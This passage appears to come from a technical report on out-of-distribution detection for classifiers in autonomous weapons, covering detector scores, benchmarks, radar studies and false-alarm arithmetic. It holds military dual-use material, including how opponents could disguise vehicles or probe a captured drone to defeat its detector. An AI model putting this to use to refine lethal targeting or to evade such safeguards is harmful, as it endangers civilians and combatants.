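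Most research focuses on new classes. *MultiOOD* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) includes two kinds of test for them. In a "near" test, the model trains on some of a dataset's classes and the rest are treated as unfamiliar, so only the class changes. In a "far" test, the unfamiliar examples come from a different dataset, so the conditions change as well. Near tests are harder and probably more relevant to a weapon, which has to distinguish a missile launcher from a crane truck on the same road.

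Researchers usually want a classifier to work correctly in new conditions without raising an alarm. In snow, for example, a weapon needs an alarm only if its classifier fails there. A detector cannot directly measure whether the classifier will fail, because an unfamiliar image can still get the right label.

### Setting the threshold

A detector gives each input x a score S(x), which is high for familiar inputs in the convention used here. It raises an alarm when S(x) falls below a threshold λ. Developers usually choose λ so that 95% of held-out familiar examples pass. These examples come from the same source as the training data, but the network did not train on them. Training examples would be a poor guide because the network has already fitted them, so their scores are likely to be too high.

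This procedure requires no unfamiliar examples, which helps because nobody has a representative sample of the unfamiliar inputs a war might produce. However, it controls only how often familiar inputs trigger a false alarm. The detector could miss 5% of unfamiliar inputs or 80%, and the held-out data can't be used to estimate that share.

Familiar images can also cause frequent false alarms. If 5% of them set off the alarm and the weapon checks ten images a second, there is a false alarm every two seconds on average. Moving the threshold so that 99% of familiar images pass reduces this to one every ten seconds, but more unfamiliar objects then pass too.

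### Confidence and energy

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the confidence of the winning label. Its technical name is maximum softmax probability, after the softmax formula that converts raw scores into confidences:

S(x) = the largest value of e^(fᵢ) / (e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + … + e^(f_K))

Here fᵢ is the raw score for label i, and K is the number of labels. A confidence of 91% on noise means little as a probability, but it can still help detect the noise if correct answers on familiar images tend to get 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that such a difference usually exists, though it shrinks when the unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data.

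Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the raw scores before the conversion. They define the energy of an input as:

E(x) = −T × ln(e^(f₁/T) + e^(f₂/T) + … + e^(f_K/T))

T is an adjustable constant, set to 1 below, and ln is the natural logarithm. Training tends to give familiar inputs low energy, so the detector uses −E(x) as its score. This negative energy measures the total evidence for all the known labels and is usually close to the highest raw score.

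Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize tanks, trucks and buses. Its developers run 1,000 held-out pictures through it and find that 950 have a top confidence of at least 70%, and that 950 have a negative energy of at least 6.5. They use these two values as thresholds. For the harvester in the table, the negative energy is ln(e⁴ + e⁰ + e⁻¹), or 4.0.

| Object | Raw scores (tank, truck, bus) | Top confidence | Negative energy | Which score raises an alarm? |
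|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck on a clear day | 3, 8, 5 | 95% | 8.1 | Neither |
| Combine harvester | 4, 0, −1 | 98% | 4.0 | Energy |
| Tracked excavator | 7, 6.8, 1 | 55% | 7.6 | Confidence |
| Tank in fog | 4, 3.5, 3 | 51% | 4.7 | Both |
| Decoy tank | 9, 2, 4 | 99% | 9.0 | Neither |

The harvester gets higher confidence than the real truck because confidence depends only on the gaps between the raw scores. Energy also reflects how high those scores are. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier of animals and vehicles had a confidence of 1.0 for a familiar picture and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

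Energy is not better for every object. The excavator scores high as both a tank and a truck, so its total is high, and only the split between the two labels shows that it is unfamiliar. The foggy tank sets off both alarms although its label is right, so it counts as a false alarm. The decoy's raw scores do not distinguish it from a real tank.

Both scores work with a classifier that has already been trained and add almost nothing to its running time. But both use only the network's last step, by which point the network may already have discarded whatever made the object look odd.

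### Distance from the training data

A network computes its raw scores from an image's features, and several detectors measure how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each feature normally varies. Developers first compute the average features of each class, μ_c, and one covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score for an image with features z is then:

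S(x) = the largest value, over all classes c, of −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The formula subtracts the class average, divides by the normal variation and squares the result. The minus sign gives images closer to the average a higher score. Suppose the first feature typically varies by 1 within a class and the second by 5, independently of each other. An image 4 away from the average in the first feature is four typical deviations out, while an image 10 away in the second is two out, so the second image counts as more familiar even though its plain distance is larger.

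The method needs the labelled training data only once, to calculate the averages and the matrix. An army could add a newly captured vehicle type by computing its average and updating the matrix, without retraining the network. Lee and colleagues tested this extension on ordinary image datasets. They improved detection by combining features from several layers and slightly altering each image before scoring it, but the alteration requires extra passes through the network.

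The formula assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, checked this with a statistical test and found that the features of their network did not. Their own method drops the assumption and measures the distance to individual training examples:

S(x) = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z holds the features of the new image, rescaled to a length of 1, and z₍ₖ₎ holds those of its k-th nearest stored example. With k = 50, the score depends on the distance to the 50th nearest example. Requiring many neighbours prevents one odd or mislabelled training picture from making an odd input look normal. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) explains how to set the threshold for this method. Developers sort the distances for n reference images from smallest to largest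 and use the one at position n × (1 − α), where α is the accepted alarm rate. For 1,000 images and an alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th distance.

The method worked very badly without rescaling. Familiar images tend to have larger numbers in their feature lists, and that alone can put two familiar images far apart.

Sun and colleagues timed the methods on a classifier with 1,000 classes. Confidence and energy took 7.04 milliseconds per image, including the time to run the classifier, and the Mahalanobis distance took 35.83. Nearest neighbours took 10.31 milliseconds with all the training images stored and 7.04 with a random 1% of them, and it detected unfamiliar images about as well with the smaller set. A drone's chip may be far slower than the researchers' computer, so the relative times are more useful than the absolute ones. A weapon whose classifier has three classes would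 also need far fewer Mahalanobis calculations.

The 1% sample also saves memory. At four bytes per number, storing 2,048 features for each of a million images takes about 8 gigabytes, while storing them for 1% of the images takes 82 megabytes.

Both distances depend on features the network learned to tell known classes apart. If tracks and a long protruding arm are enough to separate tanks from trucks and buses, the network may never learn features that separate a tank from an excavator. The excavator's features then lie close to those of tanks, and neither distance shows that it is unlike the training data. Many recent detectors combine feature distances with raw scores, because each catches some inputs that the other misses.

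### Disagreement among several networks

Another approach is to train several networks for the same task and check whether they agree. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five by default. Each network learns from the full training set but starts from different random values and receives the examples in a different order. Training pushes all five towards the same answer on familiar images, but it doesn't constrain their answers in this way on unfamiliar ones, so the networks may disagree.

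They measure disagreement by comparing each network's confidences, p_m, with the average of all the networks, p̄:

disagreement = Σₘ Σᵢ p_m(i) × ln[p_m(i) / p̄(i)]

The sums run over the networks m and the labels i. Suppose one network gives 90% to tank and 10% to truck, and another gives the reverse. The average is 50% each, and the disagreement is 0.74. If both networks give 50% to each label, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero. High disagreement suggests an object on which the training data give no guidance, while a shared 50% suggests a picture that is hard to read, for example a blurred one.

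Five networks need five times the memory of one and, on a single processor, take about five times as long. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that engineers can save memory by training one smaller network to reproduce the group's outputs. Another method that needs less memory runs one network several times with random parts switched off, but in their experiments it was often overconfident about unfamiliar inputs.

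An ensemble misses inputs that mislead all its members in the same way. When the researchers trained networks on handwritten digits and showed them letters, the networks agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Knight and Leveson's 27 missile-defence programs shared mistakes even though different people wrote them. The networks in an ensemble may be more prone to shared mistakes, because they have the same training data and usually the same design.

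### Models that learn what normal images look like

A generative model learns to produce images like those in its training data. Some types can also calculate a probability density, p(x), for an image x, which should be high for typical images. A detector could raise an alarm whenever p(x) is low, and it would not need any labels.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that flagging inputs to which a model assigns low probability density can fail completely. They trained a model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on pictures of house numbers. They measured density as the number of bits needed to encode each value in an image, so fewer bits mean a more probable image. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46 bits and the house numbers 2.39, so the model rated the house numbers as more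 probable than the kind of image it was trained on.

The same thing happened with other pairs of datasets and with three types of generative model, but a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to the photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect partly to how much the pixel values vary in each dataset. If plain, uniform images tend to get high densities, a picture full of smoke or snow might pass as normal.

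A related method, reconstruction, uses a network that compresses an image into a short code and redraws it. The detector measures the error, ‖x − x̂‖², where x is the original image and x̂ is the redrawn one. A network trained only on tanks and trucks should redraw a harvester badly, producing a large error. But if it has learned to copy edges and surfaces in general, it may redraw the harvester quite well. Hendrycks and Gimpel added a reconstruction component to their classifiers, and it outperformed classifier confidence alone on some tasks but not all. Either approach requires running extra network components on every image.

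### Training with examples of the unfamiliar

Developers can also show the network unfamiliar objects during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, use a large auxiliary set of images that belong to none of the known classes. Training then minimises two things together:

total loss = classification error on familiar images + λ × penalty on outliers

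In this formula, λ sets the weight of the penalty and is unrelated to the alarm threshold. For a classifier, the penalty is smallest when the network spreads its confidence evenly over all the labels, so the network learns to favor no label when an object fits none of them. Training is meant to produce the same response to strange objects that were not among the outliers.

Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to energy. Their penalty is zero when familiar images have an energy below one limit, m_in, and outliers have an energy above another, m_out:

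penalty = max(0, E(familiar) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(outlier))²

In the three-class example, developers might want a negative energy of at least 8 for familiar images and at most 5 for outliers, which makes m_in −8 and m_out −5. The harvester, at 4.0, is already low enough and adds no penalty. The excavator, at 7.6, exceeds the limit by 2.6 and adds a penalty of 2.6², or about 6.8, so training would lower its raw scores.

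The method adds work only during training, so the finished detector runs as fast as before. Choosing the outliers is the hard part. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that the method has limits, particularly when the normal data are very diverse or the anomalies are subtle. Random everyday photographs, for instance, helped little in finding defects in manufactured parts. A weapon's developers would do better to use images of tractors, ambulances and excavators than images of cats and furniture. Ordinary photographs of these vehicles are easy to find, but infrared images taken from above are much scarcer.

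Some developers make outliers artificially. Dong and colleagues mix the features of two examples from similar classes. The result might lie halfway between a tank and a truck, where a real object of a new class could also lie. This method helps only if the unfamiliar objects in the next war resemble such mixtures.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's output into a list of plausible labels with a statistical guarantee. Suppose developers have 999 held-out images with known labels and want the list to contain the correct label at least 95% of the time. They give each image a strangeness score, equal to 1 minus the classifier's confidence in the correct label. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 950th, which might be 0.75. For a new image, the software then lists every label with a strangeness of at most 0.75, or a confidence of at least 25%.

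The model's confidences for the foggy tank are 51%, 31% and 19%, so the list is "tank or truck". A weapon could hold fire unless "tank" is the only item on the list.

The guarantee holds however poor the classifier is, because a poor classifier produces longer lists. The guarantee requires the new image to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means that all of them come from the same source in the same way. The new image is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking by strangeness, so it lands in the first 950 at least 95% of the time.

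When conditions shift, the places are no longer equally likely. Suppose the list contains the correct label for 97% of clear images and 77% of foggy ones. If 90% of the held-out images are clear, the lists contain the correct label for 95% of images overall, as promised. In the valley where four days in five are foggy, that falls to 81%, and the software keeps producing lists as before. New classes are a worse problem, because the classifier has no correct label to put in the list. The harvester's list, for example, contains only "tank".

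Developers can use the same ranking to set an alarm threshold for any of the scores above. The guarantee then limits how often familiar inputs set off the alarm, but not how often the alarm misses unfamiliar ones.

### Disagreement between kinds of sensor

A system with two modalities can compare the predictions from each, as well as fuse them. Dong and colleagues tested this on short videos of people doing activities such as climbing or fencing. One network used the video frames, and the other used optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves between frames. They measured disagreement by adding up the differences between the two networks' confidence in each label, which gives a number from 0 to 2. The average was 0.63 for familiar activities and 1.42 for unfamiliar ones.

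Dong and colleagues then trained the networks to widen this gap. The training rewards the two networks for agreeing on the correct label and for spreading their remaining confidence differently across the other labels. They should then disagree more about an unfamiliar activity, which has no correct label.

*Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition* (Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step detector that adds the fused prediction to the comparison.

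1. The network produces raw scores from each modality separately and from both together.
2. On held-out familiar data, developers fit a simple formula for each class that estimates the fused score from the separate ones: fused score ≈ w₁ × video score + w₂ × motion score + w₀. On one dataset the estimates and the actual fused scores had a correlation of 0.998.
3. For a new input, the software applies the formula and converts the estimated and the actual fused scores into confidences.
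4. It measures the distance between the two sets of confidences. A large distance suggests that the modalities are combining in a way they did not on familiar data.

The final detector also uses the raw scores and a version of the Mahalanobis distance restricted to the directions in which the training features vary least. It requires no retraining if the network already has a separate output for each modality, and Doorenbos and colleagues say such outputs are easy to add. It adds little computation compared with the fusion network. On the benchmark from Dong and colleagues, it did better on average than earlier methods, but it still missed about 40% of the unfamiliar clips on the largest set of activities.

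These results come from videos of human activities, so they are only indirect evidence about tanks in infrared. The principle should carry over to a camera and an infrared sensor, since a harvester may look like a tank in one and like a truck in the other. But a dirty lens also makes the sensors disagree, so the alarm does not distinguish a new object from a corrupted reading.

### Large pretrained models

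Many of the newest detectors start from a vision-language model trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures. One half of the model turns an image into features and the other half does the same with text, so software can measure how well a picture matches a phrase such as "a photo of a tank".

A model that matches images to text labels can also compare an image with labels for things that are not targets. Suppose a picture of a harvester has a similarity of 0.22 to "tank", 0.24 to "truck" and 0.19 to "bus". If the software multiplies these by 100 and applies the softmax formula, "truck" gets 88%. The developers then add "combine harvester" as a negative label, and its similarity is 0.31. The three original labels now total about 0.1%, so the detector raises an alarm.

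Several papers refine out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to help describe what an object is and is not. *ΔEnergy* (2025) adapts the energy method for vision-language models, with the aim of improving both accuracy in new conditions and detection. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses a multimodal large language model, which takes both images and text as input.

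These methods partly change the problem, because the three-class recogniser had no harvesters in its training data, while the large model's training pictures probably included thousands. This broader training helps a lot with ordinary civilian objects, which a weapon most needs to recognise as unfamiliar. It helps less with infrared or radar images, because captioned pictures from the internet are mostly ordinary photographs, and even less with a vehicle that nobody outside an enemy's army has photographed.

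A small weapon needs to carry only the image half of a model that compares images with text labels, because developers can convert all the labels into features beforehand. An image network with 86 million adjustable values takes up about 170 megabytes at two bytes per value. A capable drone computer could hold that, though the cheap chips in many Ukrainian drones might run the network too slowly to be useful. A multimodal language model with 7 billion values needs 14 gigabytes, or 3.5 gigabytes if engineers compress each value to half a byte, and takes much longer to process each image. A model of that size would be more realistic at the base, where it could search reconnaissance video of the area for unfamiliar objects before a mission and suggest negative labels for the drone to carry.

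## How reliable is out-of-distribution detection?

Current detectors flag almost all inputs that look nothing like their training data. They do much worse with unfamiliar objects that resemble a known class, which are probably the ones that matter most for a weapon. On the hardest recent benchmark, even the best detectors accept about half of these objects as familiar.

### Two ways to measure detection

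AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose three familiar pictures score 9, 7 and 5, and two unfamiliar ones score 6 and 2. The familiar picture scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

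The other usual measure, FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Lower is better. FPR@95 is more informative for a weapon's user than AUROC because it measures the detector's performance at one specific threshold.

AUROC can make a detector look better than it would be in use. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 99% accepts 5% of unfamiliar inputs at the 95% threshold. With an AUROC of 95% it accepts 25%, and with 90% it accepts 43%. Real scores do not follow bell curves exactly, so neither measure can replace the other. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), the best AUROCs on two sets of unfamiliar images were almost equal, at 83.3% and 84.2%, but the lowest shares of images accepted were 48.2%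 and 65.0%.

Papers define the "false positive" in FPR (false positive rate) in opposite ways. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) counts familiar inputs as positive, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts as familiar. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), counts unfamiliar inputs as positive, so a false positive is a false alarm. The AUROC is the same either way, but an army that writes a maximum FPR@95 into a contract should specify which error it means.

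Benchmarks also tend to set the threshold on the familiar test images, so that 95% of them pass. Developers of a weapon have to set it in advance, using other data. If dust lowers the scores of familiar vehicles, a threshold that let 95% of them pass in the laboratory may let far fewer pass in the field. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a study of software that identifies radio transmitters from their signals, reports separate errors for a threshold fixed in advance and one set on the test data.

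### Results on public benchmarks

Most large tests use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the familiar data. OpenOOD v1.5 uses 1.2 million of these photographs to train the classifier, another 45,000 as familiar test inputs and 5,000 for tuning, and takes the unfamiliar inputs from other collections. Zhang and colleagues label these other collections "near" or "far" according to how well detectors did on them, because closeness in meaning is hard to define with 1,000 varied classes.

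Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 detectors on EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier they tested. The table gives the best result for each of six sets of unfamiliar images.

| Set of unfamiliar images | Group in OpenOOD v1.5 | Number of images | Accepted as familiar | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | Far | 10,000 | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 17,632 | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| Textures | Far | 5,640 | 21.2% | 94.1% |
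| NINCO | Near | 5,879 | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 49,000 | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Not included | 655 | 65.0% | 84.2% |

Two things inflate these figures. The researchers picked the best detector for each set after seeing the results, which nobody can do in the field. EVA02-L had also been trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that SSB-hard's classes came from, so those classes were not really new to it. On the other hand, some of the older sets include pictures of known classes by mistake, which lowers the score of a detector that correctly accepts them.

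Results with other models show the same gap. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses a vision-language model, reports an average AUROC of 82% on the two near sets and 97% on the three far ones.

Rozumnyi and colleagues built a much harder set from labelling errors in ImageNet. They started with 2,597 photographs that a recent relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes, and kept the 655 for which annotators could agree on a class outside the list. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, but is labelled as an electric ray in ImageNet. People had accepted the wrong labels when they built ImageNet, so the objects in these photographs are unusually easy to misidentify. That makes 65% too pessimistic an estimate for unfamiliar objects in general, though it may be a fair indication for the objects a weapon is most likely to confuse with targets.

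Another advantage of the set is that its familiar and unfamiliar pictures come from the same source. When they come from different sources, software can score well by recognising the style of a collection without detecting that the object is new. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traces one inflated improvement in detection to this shortcut.

Vision-language models accepted between 72% and 87% of the 655 pictures when they used only the names of the known classes. They accepted far fewer when they also had negative labels, which are names of things outside those classes. When a language model suggested about 20 close relatives of each known class as negative labels, the average across eight models fell from 78% to 59%, and the best model accepted 51%. When the researchers supplied the true names of all 522 unfamiliar classes, the average fell to 14% and the best model accepted 6%.

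Nobody can list everything a weapon will encounter, so 6% is a limit rather than a forecast. But an army can list most kinds of civilian vehicle in a district, so developers might get part of this improvement for tractors and ambulances, at least in ordinary photographs.

### Changing the classifier or the weather

A detector that works well with one classifier can fail with another. On ResNet-50, a common network, the ASH method had the best AUROC in OpenOOD v1.5 among detectors added to a standard trained network, at 78% for near sets and 96% for far ones. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that on Swin-T, a network with a different design, ASH's average AUROC was 45%, which is worse than guessing (50%).

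The way a classifier is trained affects out-of-distribution detection, even when its design stays the same. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained differently. Detection improved as the classifier's accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of the original version, and then declined slightly. Some training methods that raise accuracy also narrow the range of the raw scores, so the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. No detector was best with every version. A software update that makes a weapon's classifier more accurate could therefore make detection worse, and the developers would need to test the classifier and detector together again.

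Detectors can also mistake known objects in new conditions for new objects. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred pictures, drawings and other unusual images of the known classes to the familiar test set, these mistakes were frequent enough to lower most detectors' near-set AUROC by more than 10 points. MOS held up best, dropping from 73% to 66%. A weapon trained in summer could have the same problem on the first day of snow, when its detector might flag every tank as unfamiliar.

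### Radar images of military vehicles

Military studies often use synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed image from echoes recorded along an aircraft's flight path. Real images are expensive to collect, so in 2021 Inkawhich and colleagues studied how to train a classifier entirely on simulated images and then use it on real ones. Adding random noise to the training images helped more than the other techniques they tried.

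Researchers mostly from US Navy and Air Force laboratories followed this approach in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They used SAMPLE, a dataset that pairs real radar images of ten types of vehicle, taken from the older MSTAR collection, with simulated copies. Without added noise, the classifiers correctly labelled only 11% to 26% of a set of real images. With the best noise level, they correctly labelled 73% to 92%, but the researchers had chosen that level using the same images.

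They then added a nearest-neighbour detector and set it to flag about 1% of inputs that resembled the training data. The table gives the range across four versions of the classifier.

| Radar images | Number | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correct labels among flagged images | Correct labels among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 10,000 | 1–2% | 69–83% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 1,345 | 48–92% | 92–98% | 83–99.9% |
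| Real, similar viewing angle | 1,345 | 16–32% | 52–78% | 76–92% |
| Real, steeper viewing angle | 114 | 82–96% | 25–80% | 36–100% |

The detector also flagged all 7,200 photographs of small objects and all 7,200 images of pure noise. These are very easy cases, since a weapon's radar would not produce photographs.

The simulated images without noise show why an unfamiliar input can still get the right label. The network had trained on noisy images, so clean ones produced unusual features, but the details that distinguish one vehicle from another were still there and probably easier to detect. Most of the alarms on these images were false.

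A classifier can also mislabel an input that closely resembles its training data. Two types of vehicle may produce nearly the same radar image from a certain angle. If both types were in the training data, an image of either will lie close to many training examples, so a detector that measures distance from those examples is unlikely to flag it, even if the classifier picks the wrong type.

On the real images at a similar angle, the most accurate of the four classifiers made 172 mistakes. The detector flagged 96 of them, along with 336 images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The researchers concluded that this kind of detection is not a good proxy for whether a classifier can do its task. That may be slightly too harsh for these images. The detector flagged 56% of the mistakes but only 32% of all the images, so its alarms did carry some information, though an alarm alone would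 still be a poor guide to whether a label is wrong.

The study held out no vehicle type, so it can't show how often the detector would catch a new one. A direct test would train a classifier on eight of the ten vehicles and show it the other two. *GEPC* (2026) also tests detection on radar images, but it treats empty sea as familiar and any ship as unfamiliar. Software could do well on that task by finding ships, even if it couldn't tell an unknown ship from a known one.

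### How well do these datasets represent a battlefield?

The images in the radar study are 64 pixels wide and show vehicles from only 70 of the 360 degrees around them. The set taken from a steeper angle has only 114 images, of two vehicle types, so chance alone could shift a measured percentage by up to about 9 points either way. For the 655 photographs in Fi-ImageNet-1k, the margin is just under 4 points.

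These margins assume that each image is an independent sample. Pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are nearly identical, so the real uncertainty is larger. The margins also do not account for conditions missing from the dataset. Clean images of single vehicles cannot show how a detector would respond to a column under netting, a burnt-out hull or a tractor parked against a barn.

ImageNet has the opposite weakness. It covers a huge variety of objects, but mostly in ordinary photographs composed to make the subject visible. Neither kind of data gives a usable estimate of how many unfamiliar vehicles a particular weapon would flag. The public tests are better evidence of which kinds of input detectors handle poorly, and their results on this are fairly consistent.

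### Why most alarms can be false

If unfamiliar inputs are rare, even a good detector mostly raises false alarms. Suppose a weapon examines 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar. Its detector catches 80% of the unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones. It misses 20 unfamiliar inputs and raises 575 alarms, of which 495 are false and only 80, or 14%, are real.

The general formula is:

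share of alarms that are real = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

π is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, c is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector catches, and f is the share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags. Developers can measure f on held-out data and estimate c with test objects. But Krumpl and colleagues treat π as unknown, and in a war it could change from one village to the next. In the table, c stays at 80% and f at 5%.

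| Unfamiliar inputs in 10,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Unfamiliar inputs let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 500 | 2% | 2 |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% | 200 |

In the middle row, the detector is still useful because it cuts the share of unfamiliar inputs among those reaching the next stage from 1% to 0.2%. But an operator who sees six false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss every alarm.

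If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% lowers the catch rate from 80% to 56%. The detector then raises 155 alarms, of which 56 are real, and misses 44 unfamiliar inputs. An 80% catch rate is optimistic for objects close to the training data. If the detector accepted 65% of those objects at the 5% false alarm rate, as the best detector did with EVA02-L on Fi-ImageNet-1k, it would catch 35, miss 65 and still raise 495 false alarms.

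A larger share of alarms is real if the weapon runs the detector only on inputs that the classifier has labelled as targets. Suppose the classifier labels 200 familiar inputs and 30 unfamiliar ones as tanks. At the original rates, the detector raises 10 false alarms and 24 real ones, so 71% of the alarms are real. The catch rate would probably be lower for this group, because objects that a classifier mistakes for tanks tend to share features with tanks. If it fell to 50%, there would still be 15 real alarms against 10 false ones, but 15 unfamiliar objects would pass with the label "tank", and some of them could be tractors with people inside.

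### Can detection work in principle?

Some researchers argue that the difficulty is more fundamental than imperfect software. Nalisnick and colleagues found that generative models could assign higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of photographs the models were trained on. For one family of these models, they showed mathematically that this would happen whatever parameter values the model learned in training. They warned against relying on probability density alone to decide whether an input resembles the training data.

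A biased coin shows how a very probable input can still be abnormal. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. That sequence is about 10⁷⁰ times as likely as any particular sequence with 600 heads and 400 tails, but it practically never happens because there are vastly more mixed sequences. A plain, smooth image can likewise have a high density but little resemblance to anything in the training set.

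Nalisnick and colleagues point to other measures and training methods that work better, and they do not conclude that generative models are useless for detection. For example, a detector could also raise an alarm when the density is unusually high. This would catch the images of house numbers, but not an unfamiliar image with a normal density.

Building on work from 2022, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) asked in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* when a method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. In learning theory, a task is learnable if some method can get as close as desired to the best possible result, given enough training data. They identified a condition that every learnable case must meet and proved that in several settings no method can meet this standard.

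The basic difficulty is that the best detector depends on where the weapon will be used, which developers cannot learn from the training images, however many they have. For example, a weapon trained on images of tanks, trucks and buses might be used in either of two districts. The first has no excavators. The second has many, and some of their features overlap with those of tanks. The best detector for the first district would accept inputs in the overlapping region, while the best one for the second might have to flag them.

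Fang and colleagues note that some conditions behind these proofs may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) describes the existing theory as highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. It distinguishes uniform learnability, where one amount of data is enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount can depend on the case. Under the second, looser requirement, several of the negative results become positive. The mathematics is sound, but it helps a weapon's developers less than it might seem, because they would still need to know something about the case they face before they could tell whether they had enough data.

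*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the more practical objection that distance and confidence methods don't measure whether an input comes from outside the training data. Distance methods measure whether the input has unusual features, and confidence methods measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label fits best. The researchers trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a distance method to detect dogs. Its AUROC was 54%, barely better than guessing, because the training task hadn't required the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat.

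The researchers also tested how much better a distance method could do. They trained a simple program on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has, and even it could not fully separate the harder unfamiliar sets from the familiar images. A Mahalanobis detector using the same features improved by more than 10 points on average when the researchers kept only the most useful ones. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those features, and a choice that helped with one set made the detector worse on others.

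Li and colleagues argue that larger models, ensembles and training with outliers do not remove the underlying mismatch. But they acknowledge that existing methods sometimes get reasonable benchmark results, and the newer figures for EVA02-L are better still on most sets. A method that measures something other than novelty can still catch most new objects if its network has learned a wide enough range of features. The experiment with the 522 true names also shows that large vision-language models already hold most of the information needed to separate the deceptive pictures, but lack a list of what to look for.

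The objection is a convincing argument against guarantees, but a weaker one against using detectors at all. It is strongest for a small network trained only on a few military vehicles, which is roughly what a cheap drone can carry. Li and colleagues want to ask whether an input comes from a different distribution, but even a perfect answer would not settle whether to attack. The clean radar images, for example, did come from a different distribution, and the classifiers still labelled more than 90% of them correctly.

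### When an opponent disguises objects

All these catch rates are for unfamiliar objects that nobody altered to get past the detector, but an opponent can choose objects that will. Suppose an opponent disguises 50 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs in the earlier example so well that the detector misses them all. The detector still catches 80% of the other 50, so it raises 40 real alarms and misses 60 inputs, three times as many as before. The total number of alarms falls from 575 to 535, which could make the situation look slightly safer.

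A disguise can work even if people can't see it. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Inkawhich and others, which found that adding a detector gives attackers another part of the system to target, and that deliberately altered inputs can easily defeat existing detectors. An opponent who captured a working drone could test different paint patterns on its detector until one passed. Some detectors also store features from the training images, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a privacy risk. On a weapon, those features might help an enemy work out which features the network associates with a familiar tank.

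Opponents can also make real targets look strange. If the weapon holds fire whenever its detector raises an alarm, a tank crew could try to protect itself by fixing odd panels and branches to the hull. This is much easier than building a convincing decoy, since the tank only has to look unlike the training images. A force whose attacks keep being stopped this way will be tempted to make the detector less sensitive or switch it off, which would also weaken or remove the protection it gives civilian vehicles.

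## What should a weapon do when its data cannot be trusted?

An alarm means only that the weapon's picture of its surroundings may be wrong. The weapon still needs a fallback, which is what it does when it can no longer rely on its normal function, and every fallback puts somebody at risk.

| Response | What it needs | Whom it can endanger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and keep looking | Time, fuel and a way to stay near the target | Troops or crew whom the target attacks in the meantime |
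| Break off | Room to turn away and a safe place to come down | People near the place where the weapon lands or crashes |
| Ask an operator | A data link, a usable picture and a free operator | Troops exposed by the delay, or civilians if the operator approves a mistake |
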